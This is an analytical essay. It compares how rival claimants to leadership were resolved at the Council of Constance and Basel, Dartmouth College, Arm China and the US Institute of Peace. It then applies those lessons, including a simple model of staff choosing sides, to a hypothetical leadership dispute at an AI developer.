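John XXIII called the Council of Constance because King Ladislaus of Naples had driven him out of Rome, and the German king Sigismund, whose protection he sought, wanted a council. John later fled, and the council captured and deposed him in May 1415. It had already decreed that nobody could begin a papal election without its consent, and it now ruled that none of the three claimants could be re-elected, as the decrees on the Clerus website show. The council waited almost two and a half years before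 choosing a new pope, and used the time to deal with the other two claimants.

Gregory XII was old and had few supporters left, but he would not resign to a council that John had called, so the council let Gregory summon it himself. On July 4, 1415, eight months after the council began meeting, his representatives read out a document in which he summoned it, and Malatesta then announced Gregory's resignation. The council approved the resignation, recognized his cardinals, and made him a cardinal bishop and a papal legate.

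This arrangement let each side keep its own version of events. Gregory's supporters could say that the true pope had authorized the council and then freely resigned, while John's former supporters could say that the council had been valid from the start and had accepted Gregory's authorization only for the sake of peace.

The disagreement continues, though both groups are gone. Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Concilium Constantiense* argues that a genuine general council existed only after Gregory's summons. On that view, Haec Sancta, the decree requiring even a pope to obey the council, did not bind the church because it was passed three months before the summons. Someone who thinks that Pisa had validly deposed Gregory in 1409 would answer that his summons added nothing to the council's authority. The council at Constance had good reason not to settle the point, since either answer would have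 offended people whose support it needed.

Benedict XIII would not resign on any terms, so Sigismund tried to win over his supporters. In July 1415 he left Constance for Perpignan to meet Benedict and King Ferdinand of Aragon. Benedict fled rather than listen to them. In the Treaty of Narbonne that December, the kings and their allies agreed on a way for Benedict's bishops to join the gathering at Constance without admitting that it had already been a council. According to CSUN, his former followers would summon a council to meet at Constance, and the council already there would summon them. The united council would then deal with Benedict.

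Aragon withdrew its obedience from Benedict in January 1416, and a Spanish nation joined the council that October. Castile's envoys followed. By the time the council deposed Benedict in July 1417, he had retreated with a handful of followers to Peñiscola, a castle on the Spanish coast.

Even then the schism did not end completely. Scotland kept recognizing Benedict for about a year after the council elected a new pope. When Benedict died in 1423, his few remaining cardinals elected a successor, who gave up his claim in 1429. Neither man could do much harm, because no large kingdom would fight for either of them.

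### The electorate of 1417

The council still had to choose a pope whom all the former obediences would accept, and decide whether to reform the church first, as Sigismund wanted. In July 1417 Henry V of England, who hoped that a new pope would help legitimize his campaign in Normandy, ordered his delegates to follow a united policy. The delegates then supported holding the election, and Sigismund gave way, according to Catholic Herald.

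The delegates spent most of October arguing over who should vote. CSUN's account follows the journal of Guillaume Fillastre, a cardinal who took part. The Italians and French wanted a simple ballot. The Germans objected that they and the English would be heavily outnumbered, and Fillastre objected that a pope could win without a single cardinal's vote. The English then offered to leave the election to the cardinals if the English and the Germans, who had no cardinals, each received a vote alongside them. The cardinals and the Italians refused.

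On October 22 d'Ailly, now a cardinal, proposed that the cardinals and each of the five nations vote separately, and that a candidate need two-thirds of every group to win. The council adopted a version of this plan with 23 cardinals and 30 deputies, six from each nation. The table shows the requirements and the votes for Cardinal Oddone Colonna in the count on the morning of November 11.

| Group | Electors | Needed | Enough to block | For Colonna |
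|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinals | 23 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Italian deputies | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| French deputies | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| German deputies | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| English deputies | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Spanish deputies | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A winner needed at least 36 of the 53 votes, but three deputies from one nation, less than 6% of the electors, could block anyone. A cardinal from Pisa objected to the plan for much this reason. Yet the veto is also why so many different groups could accept it:

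- **The cardinals** shared the vote but kept their own, so nobody could become pope without sixteen of them. The council also promised that the arrangement was for this election only.
- **The Italians** could not win by numbers alone, but they had fifteen of the 23 cardinals, only one short of the sixteen needed.
- **The French** suspected that the English were secretly promoting Henry Beaufort, the bishop of Winchester and Henry V's uncle. Three French deputies could now stop him.
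- **The Germans and English**, who had no cardinals, gained the same power over the result as any other nation.
- **The Spanish** had joined the council late and had only one cardinal, but they voted as equals of the nations that had been there from the beginning.

The electors entered a lakeside merchants' hall on November 8. When they voted on November 11, each could name more than one candidate. Colonna received 24 votes in total and Cardinal Amadeo of Saluzzo 23, but three other candidates had more support than Colonna among the cardinals. Then the cardinal from Pisa announced that twenty electors were switching to Colonna, which gave him fifteen cardinals and enough deputies in four nations. Fillastre and another French cardinal, Pierre de Foix, talked it over and joined him for the sake of unity. The rest followed, and Colonna became Martin V.

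According to an English chronicle, the bishop of London started the rush to Colonna. Fillastre's version is more credible, according to CSUN, because he was in the room and the chronicler may have been swayed by national pride. The election decree required electors to swear to put aside any preference for their own nation. But all six English deputies voted for Colonna, apparently on Henry V's orders, so the oath probably mattered less than the vetoes.

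Colonna also suited a divided church because followers of both the Roman and Pisan lines could regard him as one of their own, though Benedict's could not. He had become a cardinal under the Roman line, was one of the seven who left Gregory at Lucca in a single evening, and had then taken part in the Pisan elections.

The council made the result easier to accept by recognizing most earlier appointments. It let cardinals appointed by rival popes vote without asking which of those popes had been genuine. A clause reproduced by Florida International University declared everyone at the council fit to take part in its acts and made good any defects. Even Benedict's remaining cardinals could have voted if they had arrived and joined the council before the election ended. The hall had 53 cells for the electors and three more for absentees. The council also confirmed the acts that Gregory had properly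 carried out for his own followers. Without such measures, thousands of priests and bishops might have had to defend a defeated pope to keep their jobs.

Two of Gregory's nephews, both cardinals, complained to Sigismund that none of the thirty deputies came from their uncle's old following. The nations replied that they had voted without regard to which pope a candidate had followed, and that Gregory's people had failed to win majorities. The nephews accepted this answer, or at least entered the conclave, where they and two of Gregory's other cardinals had votes.

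### Why Basel failed

The Council of Basel opened in 1431, and Pope Eugenius IV, Martin's successor, soon tried to dissolve it. The council refused to disband, and Eugenius backed down two years later. In 1437 he ordered it to move to Italy, where he was about to negotiate a reunion with the Greek church. Many of its leading members went, including its president, Cardinal Julian Cesarini. Those who stayed in Basel declared it an article of faith that a council outranks a pope, and on June 25, 1439, they deposed Eugenius as a heretic for defying it.

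Thirty-two deputies and one cardinal elected Amadeus VIII, duke of Savoy, in November, and he became Felix V. Amadeus was a respected ruler and a layman whose wife had died in 1428. He had money and his own territory, but outside Savoy he got much lasting support only from parts of Switzerland, some German princes and towns, and several universities.

Basel could cite Haec Sancta as a precedent, so doctrine cannot explain why Constance succeeded and Basel failed. This supports Crowder's view that political support mattered more than doctrine.

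The biggest difference was that Constance faced three popes with disputed claims, while Basel faced one whom everyone, including the council itself, had accepted. Constance could present its election of a new pope as the end of a schism, but Basel's election started one, and rulers who remembered the last schism had good reason to stay out of it.

Like Pisa, Basel passed sentence on its opponent, Eugenius, before winning over his supporters. Sigismund, who had spent a year and a half traveling between kings on behalf of Constance, died in 1437, and nobody did the same work for Basel. France adopted many of Basel's reforms in 1438 but continued to recognize Eugenius. The German princes declared themselves neutral and used this to bargain. In early 1447 Eugenius won their recognition with generous concessions, including restoring two archbishops he had deposed for supporting Felix. Rulers could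 thus get much of what they wanted from the council without accepting its pope.

Eugenius also had his own council, at Florence. Eleven days after his opponents deposed him, it announced a union between the Latin and Greek churches. The union did not last, but it made him appear to be healing a division in the church just as the council at Basel was creating a new one.

These comparisons rest on very few cases, and Constance was also lucky. Ladislaus of Naples died in 1414, before he could interfere with the council, and after 36 years of schism most rulers were tired of it. Still, Felix's claim ended much as Gregory's had. By 1449 Eugenius was dead and his successor, Nicholas V, was willing to be generous. Felix resigned that April in return for a cardinal's rank. What remained of his council, by then in Lausanne, elected Nicholas, who had already been pope for two years, and dissolved itself.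 In December Nicholas reappointed Louis de La Palud, one of Felix's cardinals, as a cardinal of the reunited church.

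## When a removal leaves two leaders today

Organizations still end up with two people or boards that each claim to lead and each have followers. This happened at Dartmouth College in the 1810s, at the Chinese arm of the chip designer Arm in 2020, and at the United States Institute of Peace in 2025. In all three cases, much depended on who held the seal, the building and the accounts during the legal dispute.

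### Dartmouth College, 1815 to 1819

Dartmouth's royal charter of 1769 put the college under a self-perpetuating board of twelve trustees. John Wheelock, the founder's son, had been president since 1779. After years of quarrels with the trustees, he attacked them in an anonymous pamphlet in 1815 and asked the New Hampshire legislature to investigate. That August the trustees dismissed him and replaced him with Francis Brown, a young minister.

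Wheelock's dismissal then became an issue in state politics. The next governor, William Plumer, took Wheelock's side, and in June 1816 the legislature renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to 21 and let the governor and his council fill the new seats. The old trustees refused to recognize these changes. In February 1817 the enlarged board declared Brown dismissed and made Wheelock president again. Wheelock died in April, and his son-in-law William Allen succeeded him.

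For two years Hanover had two presidents and two faculties. The university occupied the buildings, so the college taught in rooms nearby, and most of the students went with it. The university also had the seal, the original charter, the records and the account books, because the college's treasurer, William Woodward, had changed sides and kept them. The college sued Woodward to get them back, and to decide that claim a court had to decide which board was the lawful one.

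New Hampshire's highest court ruled for the university in November 1817. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* in February 1819. It held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The university closed, and the college moved back into its buildings.

The Supreme Court settled who the trustees were without considering whether they had been right to dismiss Wheelock. Justice Joseph Story added that a state could reserve the power to change the charters it granted, and many states, including Delaware, have since done so. A modern legislature would therefore have more freedom than New Hampshire's did. The college had lost its premises and seal but kept most of its students, which is probably why it survived until the Court ruled.

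### Arm China, 2020 to 2022

Unlike an ownerless organization, Arm China had shareholders who could elect a board in the ordinary way. Arm, which belonged to the Japanese investor SoftBank, had sold a majority stake in the business in 2018. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest (TechNode, 2022). The South China Morning Post's *SoftBank chip tech firm Arm says China joint venture CEO fired* quotes Arm's description of "serious irregularities". The board named two interim chiefs, but Wu refused to leave.

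He could refuse because he had the company seal, or chop, which makes a Chinese company's documents official, much as an authorized signature does elsewhere. Wu was also Arm China's registered legal representative, the person the authorities treat as able to act for the company. An application to change the representative ordinarily carries the company's seal, so the board needed the seal Wu held to replace him in that role. PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* describes how little the owners could do while the authorities in Shenzhen still recognized Wu.

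The owners ended this deadlock almost two years later through the registry. On April 29, 2022, Arm and the other majority shareholders announced that the board had voted unanimously to appoint Liu Renchen and Eric Chen as joint chief executives, and that Shenzhen had registered Liu as legal representative (Arm, 2022). The authorities also issued a new seal and business license, an Arm spokesperson told Goh and Lee (2022). Wu still held the old seal, but it no longer gave him authority to act for the company.

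*Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* (Li, 2022) reports that Wu denied ever being fired and called the new appointments invalid because the board had not ratified them. Arm China's official WeChat account published a letter recognizing Wu as leader and said more than 430 employees had signed it. Wu's supporters controlled the account, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what the staff wanted. International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO* reports that the company's statement also alleged flaws in the registration papers and rejected SoftBank's control.

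A week later, a complaint that Wu was still refusing to go appeared in Arm China's name on Weibo, another social network, according to ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*. For a few days, both sides were issuing statements as Arm China. But the new leaders could now sign contracts and deal with the authorities, and they kept control.

Having owners would not necessarily solve the problem. Arm China's owners held most of the shares and had the board's vote, and it still took them 22 months to get control of the company.

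### The United States Institute of Peace since 2025

Congress set up the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation that cannot issue shares. It does research and training on ending conflicts. Most of the facts of the takeover come from Judge Beryl Howell's 2025 opinion in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

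The Institute's board has fifteen seats. Three go automatically to the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University. The US president appoints the other twelve members with the Senate's consent. Under the statute, the US president can remove an appointed member only for cause, on the recommendation of eight voting members, or with the agreement of four congressional committees.

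On March 14, 2025, a White House official emailed the ten appointed members then in office that their positions had ended, without giving a reason or using any of these procedures. The same day, the three automatic members signed a resolution replacing the Institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson. Those three were the whole board only if the emails were valid. Otherwise the board had thirteen members and a quorum of seven, so three signatures could not replace anyone. The validity of everything Jackson and his successor did afterwards also depended on whether the emails were valid.

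Moose's side controlled the building at first and turned away staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. It also suspended its private security firm and switched off the guards' badges, fearing that officials would pressure them into opening the doors. Several guards came anyway on March 17, after DOGE officials had threatened their firm's government contracts. One still had a physical key. Moose's staff locked the building down and called the city police to report a trespass. The police let Jackson in and escorted Moose out.

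Two days later, DOGE staff got into the Institute's computer systems with help from its own technicians. By the end of the month the new leaders had fired nearly all of the more than 400 employees. Two of the automatic directors then replaced Jackson with Nate Cavanaugh, a DOGE official, who signed the headquarters over to another federal agency for nothing. Private donors had paid $70 million towards the building. The directors also ordered the transfer of the Institute's endowment, which had held $25 million.

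The courts have since gone back and forth. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* lists the rulings in order up to November 2025.

- **March 19, 2025:** Howell refused the ousted directors an emergency order.
- **May 19:** She ruled that the removals were unlawful and the new leaders' acts void. Moose's side returned to the building two days later.
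- **June 27:** An appeals court paused her whole ruling, which put the government's side back in control. In its order, the D.C. Circuit (2025) thought the government would probably win.
- **July 24:** The full appeals court declined to reconsider the pause.
- **September 29:** The court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

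While the appeal was on hold, the State Department renamed the organization the Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace and put Trump's name on the headquarters (Associated Press, *Trump is fighting the Institute of Peace in court*, 2025).

The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026, by six votes to three according to the National Constitution Center. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* summarizes the ruling as barring Congress from protecting the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president. The ruling helps the government but does not end the Institute's case, because judges have disagreed about how much executive power the Institute exercises. Howell had found that it exercises little or none, while the appeals judges who paused her ruling thought the Institute probably exercises a substantial amount.

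In September 2026 the ousted directors, who still sue in the Institute's name, asked a court to stop the administration from carving Trump's name permanently into the building (Fayaz, 2026, *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building*). On September 30 the appeals court blocked the carving but left the takeover in place, according to *The Court Blocked the Carving* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage. Eighteen months after the takeover, there was still no final ruling on who led the Institute. In mid-November the same appeals court was still working out how far *Slaughter* reaches, in a hearing on the removal of members of two small government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

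| | Dartmouth | Arm China | Institute of Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival claimants | Brown against Wheelock, then Allen | The board's appointees against Wu | Moose against Jackson, then Cavanaugh |
| Seal and records | The university | Wu, until the authorities issued a new seal | The government's side, apart from five weeks in 2025 |
| Premises | The university | Wu | The government's side, apart from the same five weeks |
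| Money | The treasurer's books were with the university | Wu ran the business | The new leaders ordered its transfer |
| Time with two claimants | Two years | 22 months | Over 18 months by September 2026 |
| What ended it | The Supreme Court | A new registration and seal | Nothing yet |

### Asking a court who holds office

Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, has a special lawsuit for this situation. Under section 225(a) of its General Corporation Law, a shareholder, a director, or an officer whose title is in dispute can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an election, appointment, removal or resignation was valid. If two people claim the same post, the judge can declare who holds it and order the company to produce the relevant records. A director of the OpenAI Foundation could probably bring such a case on their own.

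The court keeps these cases narrow so that it can decide them quickly, often within weeks or a few months. The judge looks at notice, quorum, votes and sometimes good faith, and leaves claims for damages to another lawsuit. With a board like the one in the earlier six-director example, the case might depend on whether an email reached the last ally 48 hours before the meeting. At Anthropic, a dispute could begin a level higher, with two groups each claiming to be the trustees who vote the Class T stock. Trust law would govern that question, but the same court also hears trust cases.

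A section 225 ruling decides whether a leader's removal was valid. Such a ruling would have been very useful to the owners of Arm China, where Wu denied that he had lost his post. It would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because hardly anyone in that dispute claimed the vote was invalid.

**Interim orders.** Even a fast case takes weeks, and both sides can do damage in that time. Delaware judges therefore often issue a status quo order that lasts until the ruling. It typically lets ordinary business continue but forbids the people in charge to sell major assets, issue shares or dismiss senior staff without notifying the other side. The side requesting the order must show a reasonable chance of winning and a threat of harm that money could not repair.

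In the Institute's case, Howell refused an emergency order in March 2025, partly because the Institute's legal status was unclear and partly because the ousted directors could claim harm to the Institute only if they were still its directors, which was the main question in the case. Two months later she ruled that they were, but by then the staff had gone and the building was in another agency's name.

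In October 2025 the directors tried a smaller request. In *Motion of Plaintiffs-Appellees for Partial Vacatur of Stay Pending Appeal*, Goldfarb, Jernigan and Murphy (2025) asked the appeals court to restore only the parts of Howell's ruling that voided the property transfers and barred new ones. The request would not have put the directors back in office, and it left the people in charge free to do basic caretaking. The directors feared they would win the appeal and take over an organization with nothing left in it. They also alleged that the headquarters had leaks, rats and roaches. The court refused in November because it did not think circumstances had changed enough.

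The request was sensible, and a judge deciding between two possible leaders of an AI developer might well grant a similar one. But a freeze usually leaves day-to-day control with whoever has it when the case begins, which gives both sides a reason to take control before going to court.

**Outsiders who relied on the wrong leader.** Suppliers and banks cannot check the minutes of every board meeting, so the law protects people who deal honestly with someone who appears to hold an office. Under the de facto officer doctrine, a court can hold an organization to the acts of someone who occupied a post with some claim to it, even if the appointment turns out to be defective. A related rule, apparent authority, binds an organization when its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that someone could act for it.

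Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive on Friday afternoon and tells nobody. On Saturday the chief executive signs a $50 million order for chips. The seller had no reason to doubt the chief executive's authority, so the company probably has to honor the order. If the dismissal had instead been front-page news for four days when the seller signed on Tuesday, the seller could hardly claim to have been misled.

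Outsiders lose this protection in a public dispute, when they most want it. A careful bank that receives two sets of instructions will follow neither, and may hand the money to a court and let the claimants argue over it. The agency that took the Institute's headquarters would have trouble using either rule, because it paid nothing and belonged to the same government that had installed Cavanaugh.

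### A model of choosing sides

None of these disputes ended quickly, and the one at the Institute of Peace is still in court. Meanwhile, staff had to decide whom to obey, and for most of them the choice probably depended on what their colleagues did. A small model with invented numbers can show when one side collapses and when both survive.

Suppose a worker gains 10 times the share of their contacts who are on the same side, because it is hard to do a job when one's colleagues take orders from somebody else. The worker gains another 3 for siding with the leader they prefer. If *q* is the share of contacts on the other side, then:

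- staying with the preferred leader is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 3
- changing sides is worth 10*q*

The worker changes sides when 10*q* is greater than 13 − 10*q*, which happens when *q* is greater than 0.65.

| Contacts on the other side | Value of staying | Value of changing sides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 5 | Stays |
| 60% | 7 | 6 | Stays |
| 65% | 6.5 | 6.5 | Indifferent |
| 70% | 6 | 7 | Changes sides |
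| 90% | 4 | 9 | Changes sides |

Suppose an organization has 100 workers who all deal with one another about equally. If 70 prefer the old leader and 30 the new one, each of the 30 finds about 70% of their contacts on the other side and gives in, so the old leader ends up with everybody. If the split is 60 to 40, both camps keep their members. But if just six of the 40 switch to the old leader, the remaining 34 find about 66% of their contacts on the other side and switch too.

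But the two camps last when people deal mostly with their own camp. If 80% of a worker's contacts are in the same camp, staying with the preferred leader is worth 8 + 3 = 11 and leaving is worth 2, so nobody leaves. The camps would last even if many members came to privately prefer the other leader, because for those members staying is worth 8 and crossing over is worth only 2 + 3 = 5.

Persuading such people one at a time is a waste of effort, because each convert would leave most of their colleagues behind. Moving a group together can work. If half of a worker's camp switches at once, the share of the worker's contacts still in the camp falls from 80% to 40%. Members who privately prefer the other leader then gain 4 by staying and 9 by leaving, while truly loyal members still gain slightly more by staying (7) than by leaving (6).

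### How well the model fits

The papal schism fits the model best, though clergy are only analogous to employees. A priest in Castile dealt mainly with other Castilians, so he had little reason to obey a different pope than his neighbors did. The schism ended when whole kingdoms moved together, as the model would predict.

At OpenAI in November 2023, most employees worked closely together, and the letter showed everyone how many colleagues had signed. The model predicts that the smaller side collapses quickly under those conditions, and about nine in ten employees signed. It also predicts the same near unanimity whether 70% or 95% of the staff initially preferred Altman, which is another reason not to treat the signatures as a count of his supporters. But the model leaves out Microsoft's job offers, which made siding with Altman safer whatever one's colleagues did.

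Arm China only partly fits this pattern. Its employees presumably dealt far more with one another than with Arm's staff in Britain, which helps explain why a camp loyal to Wu could last. But the camp lost control after the authorities registered a new legal representative, which changed who could lawfully sign for the company even though the employees still dealt with the same people.

Dartmouth fits the model badly. Hanover was a small place where the two sides could not avoid each other, and most students had chosen the college, so under the model the university should have emptied within months. It lasted two years because it had the buildings and the state government's support.

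At the Institute of Peace, the staff's choice hardly mattered. The new leaders wanted to reduce the organization to its legal minimum, so they didn't need anyone's cooperation and dismissed nearly everyone. The model's assumption that a leader without workers has lost did not hold there.

The model also omits wages, legal risk, the fear of reprisals and the option of quitting. It gives every worker the same weight, although an engineer with the right passwords may matter more than a hundred colleagues. In the model, everyone must choose a side, but many real workers will try to avoid choosing until one side has won. Its most useful lesson is probably that a board expecting a close contest should try to win over connected groups before it announces anything, because small differences in early support can decide the outcome.

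### The day of removal at an AI developer

No AI developer has had two rival leaders for longer than a few days. Any description of the first day is therefore an inference from how such companies work and from the three cases. The equivalent of Wu's seal would be a handful of accounts and contracts.

| Asset | Who can act first | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Engineers with access to the storage | Ask a court to forbid copying, though it may come too late |
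| Administrator passwords | The security team | Persuade the team, or prove its authority to the software suppliers |
| Cloud contracts | The account's registered administrators | Send the provider a certified board resolution |
| Bank accounts | The people on the bank's list of signatories | Tell the bank about the dispute, which will probably freeze payments |
| Website and official social media accounts | The communications staff | Announce its own version elsewhere |

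Administrator passwords probably matter most, because whoever controls them can lock the other side out of nearly everything else in the table. An administrator can close a director's email account or cut off a dismissed executive's access within minutes. Administrators are usually employees several levels below the chief executive, and they may learn of the removal from the news. They need to know beforehand what counts as proof of a valid decision, because otherwise they will obey the boss they know.

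Unlike a seal, weights can be copied. Dartmouth College got its seal back, and that settled the matter. If a dismissed leader's supporters left with a copy of the weights, a judge could order its return but could never be sure that no other copy existed. However, copying the weights would be a serious crime in most circumstances, and few employees would risk prison for a chief executive. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and requires a second person to approve some kinds of access. These protections against theft also make it harder for one faction to take a copy, unless both people involved in an approval belong to it.

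Weights are of little use without enough computers to run them, so the cloud provider has great influence. Its contract is with the company, not the chief executive, which favors the lawful board. But the provider may have its own preference, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Amazon and Google might too at Anthropic, since they both supply it with computing and own large stakes in it. A provider that received conflicting instructions could reasonably keep existing services running and refuse major changes, but that neutral response would help whoever already controlled the accounts.

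A standard status quo order has a potentially dangerous gap, because it lets ordinary business continue, and an AI developer's ordinary business includes releasing new models. If the board dismissed the chief executive for hiding safety test results, but he or she still controlled the company, he or she could release the tested model without breaking the order. The board's lawyers would need to ask for a specific ban on releasing that model, deleting test records or starting new training runs.

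Most of the preparation costs little. A developer could require two people from different departments to approve any change to its most powerful accounts. It could agree with its bank and cloud provider on which document proves a change of leader, and on what each will do if it receives two conflicting ones. It could also keep a sealed copy of the critical passwords with an outside custodian, who would release them only under a court order. But the chief executive normally negotiates such contracts and appoints the security chief, so a board that raises the subject only once it has begun to doubt the leader will reveal its doubts. The board should make these arrangements while everyone is still on good terms.

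### Whether staff lose power as AI does more of the research

The Institute's new leaders could ignore the staff because they did not want the work done. An AI developer's leader who does want the work done might one day be able to ignore the developer's staff too, if AI could do it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. No leadership dispute has tested how this affects the staff's position, so what follows is inference.

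Suppose, unrealistically, that these percentages applied to all of OpenAI's research, and that 90% of the staff walked out. With no AI, a tenth of the work would continue. At the March rate, the agents would do 23% of the work and the remaining staff would do a tenth of the other 77%, for a total of about 31%. At the October rate, the total would be about 51%, so the walkout would now stop about half of the work instead of 90%.

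The true effect is surely smaller. The figure covers tasks of a few hours that somebody chose to hand to an agent, and people still have to decide what to work on and check the results. Research also tends to move at the speed of its slowest step, so a project may stop if agents do the easy half and nobody is left to do the rest.

The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to customers. After a walkout, a training run already under way might continue for some time, but the products that bring in money would run into problems much sooner. So the staff who keep those products running would hold on to their power longer than many researchers.

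Most employees will probably lose bargaining power while a few gain it. In 2023 OpenAI's board faced more than 700 employees. If a few dozen could direct enough AI agents to keep the company going, each side would need to win over only them, and could do so quietly. That might have helped a board with good evidence it could not publish, but it would also help a dismissed leader who had hired those people personally.

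AI agents generally work for whoever controls the accounts they run on. A leader who loses the staff but keeps the administrator passwords would still have a workforce, and a lawful board without those passwords might have none. Employees who left could also use AI, so a rival might need fewer of them to rebuild their work. Their threat to quit could therefore remain serious even if the company could manage without them for a while.
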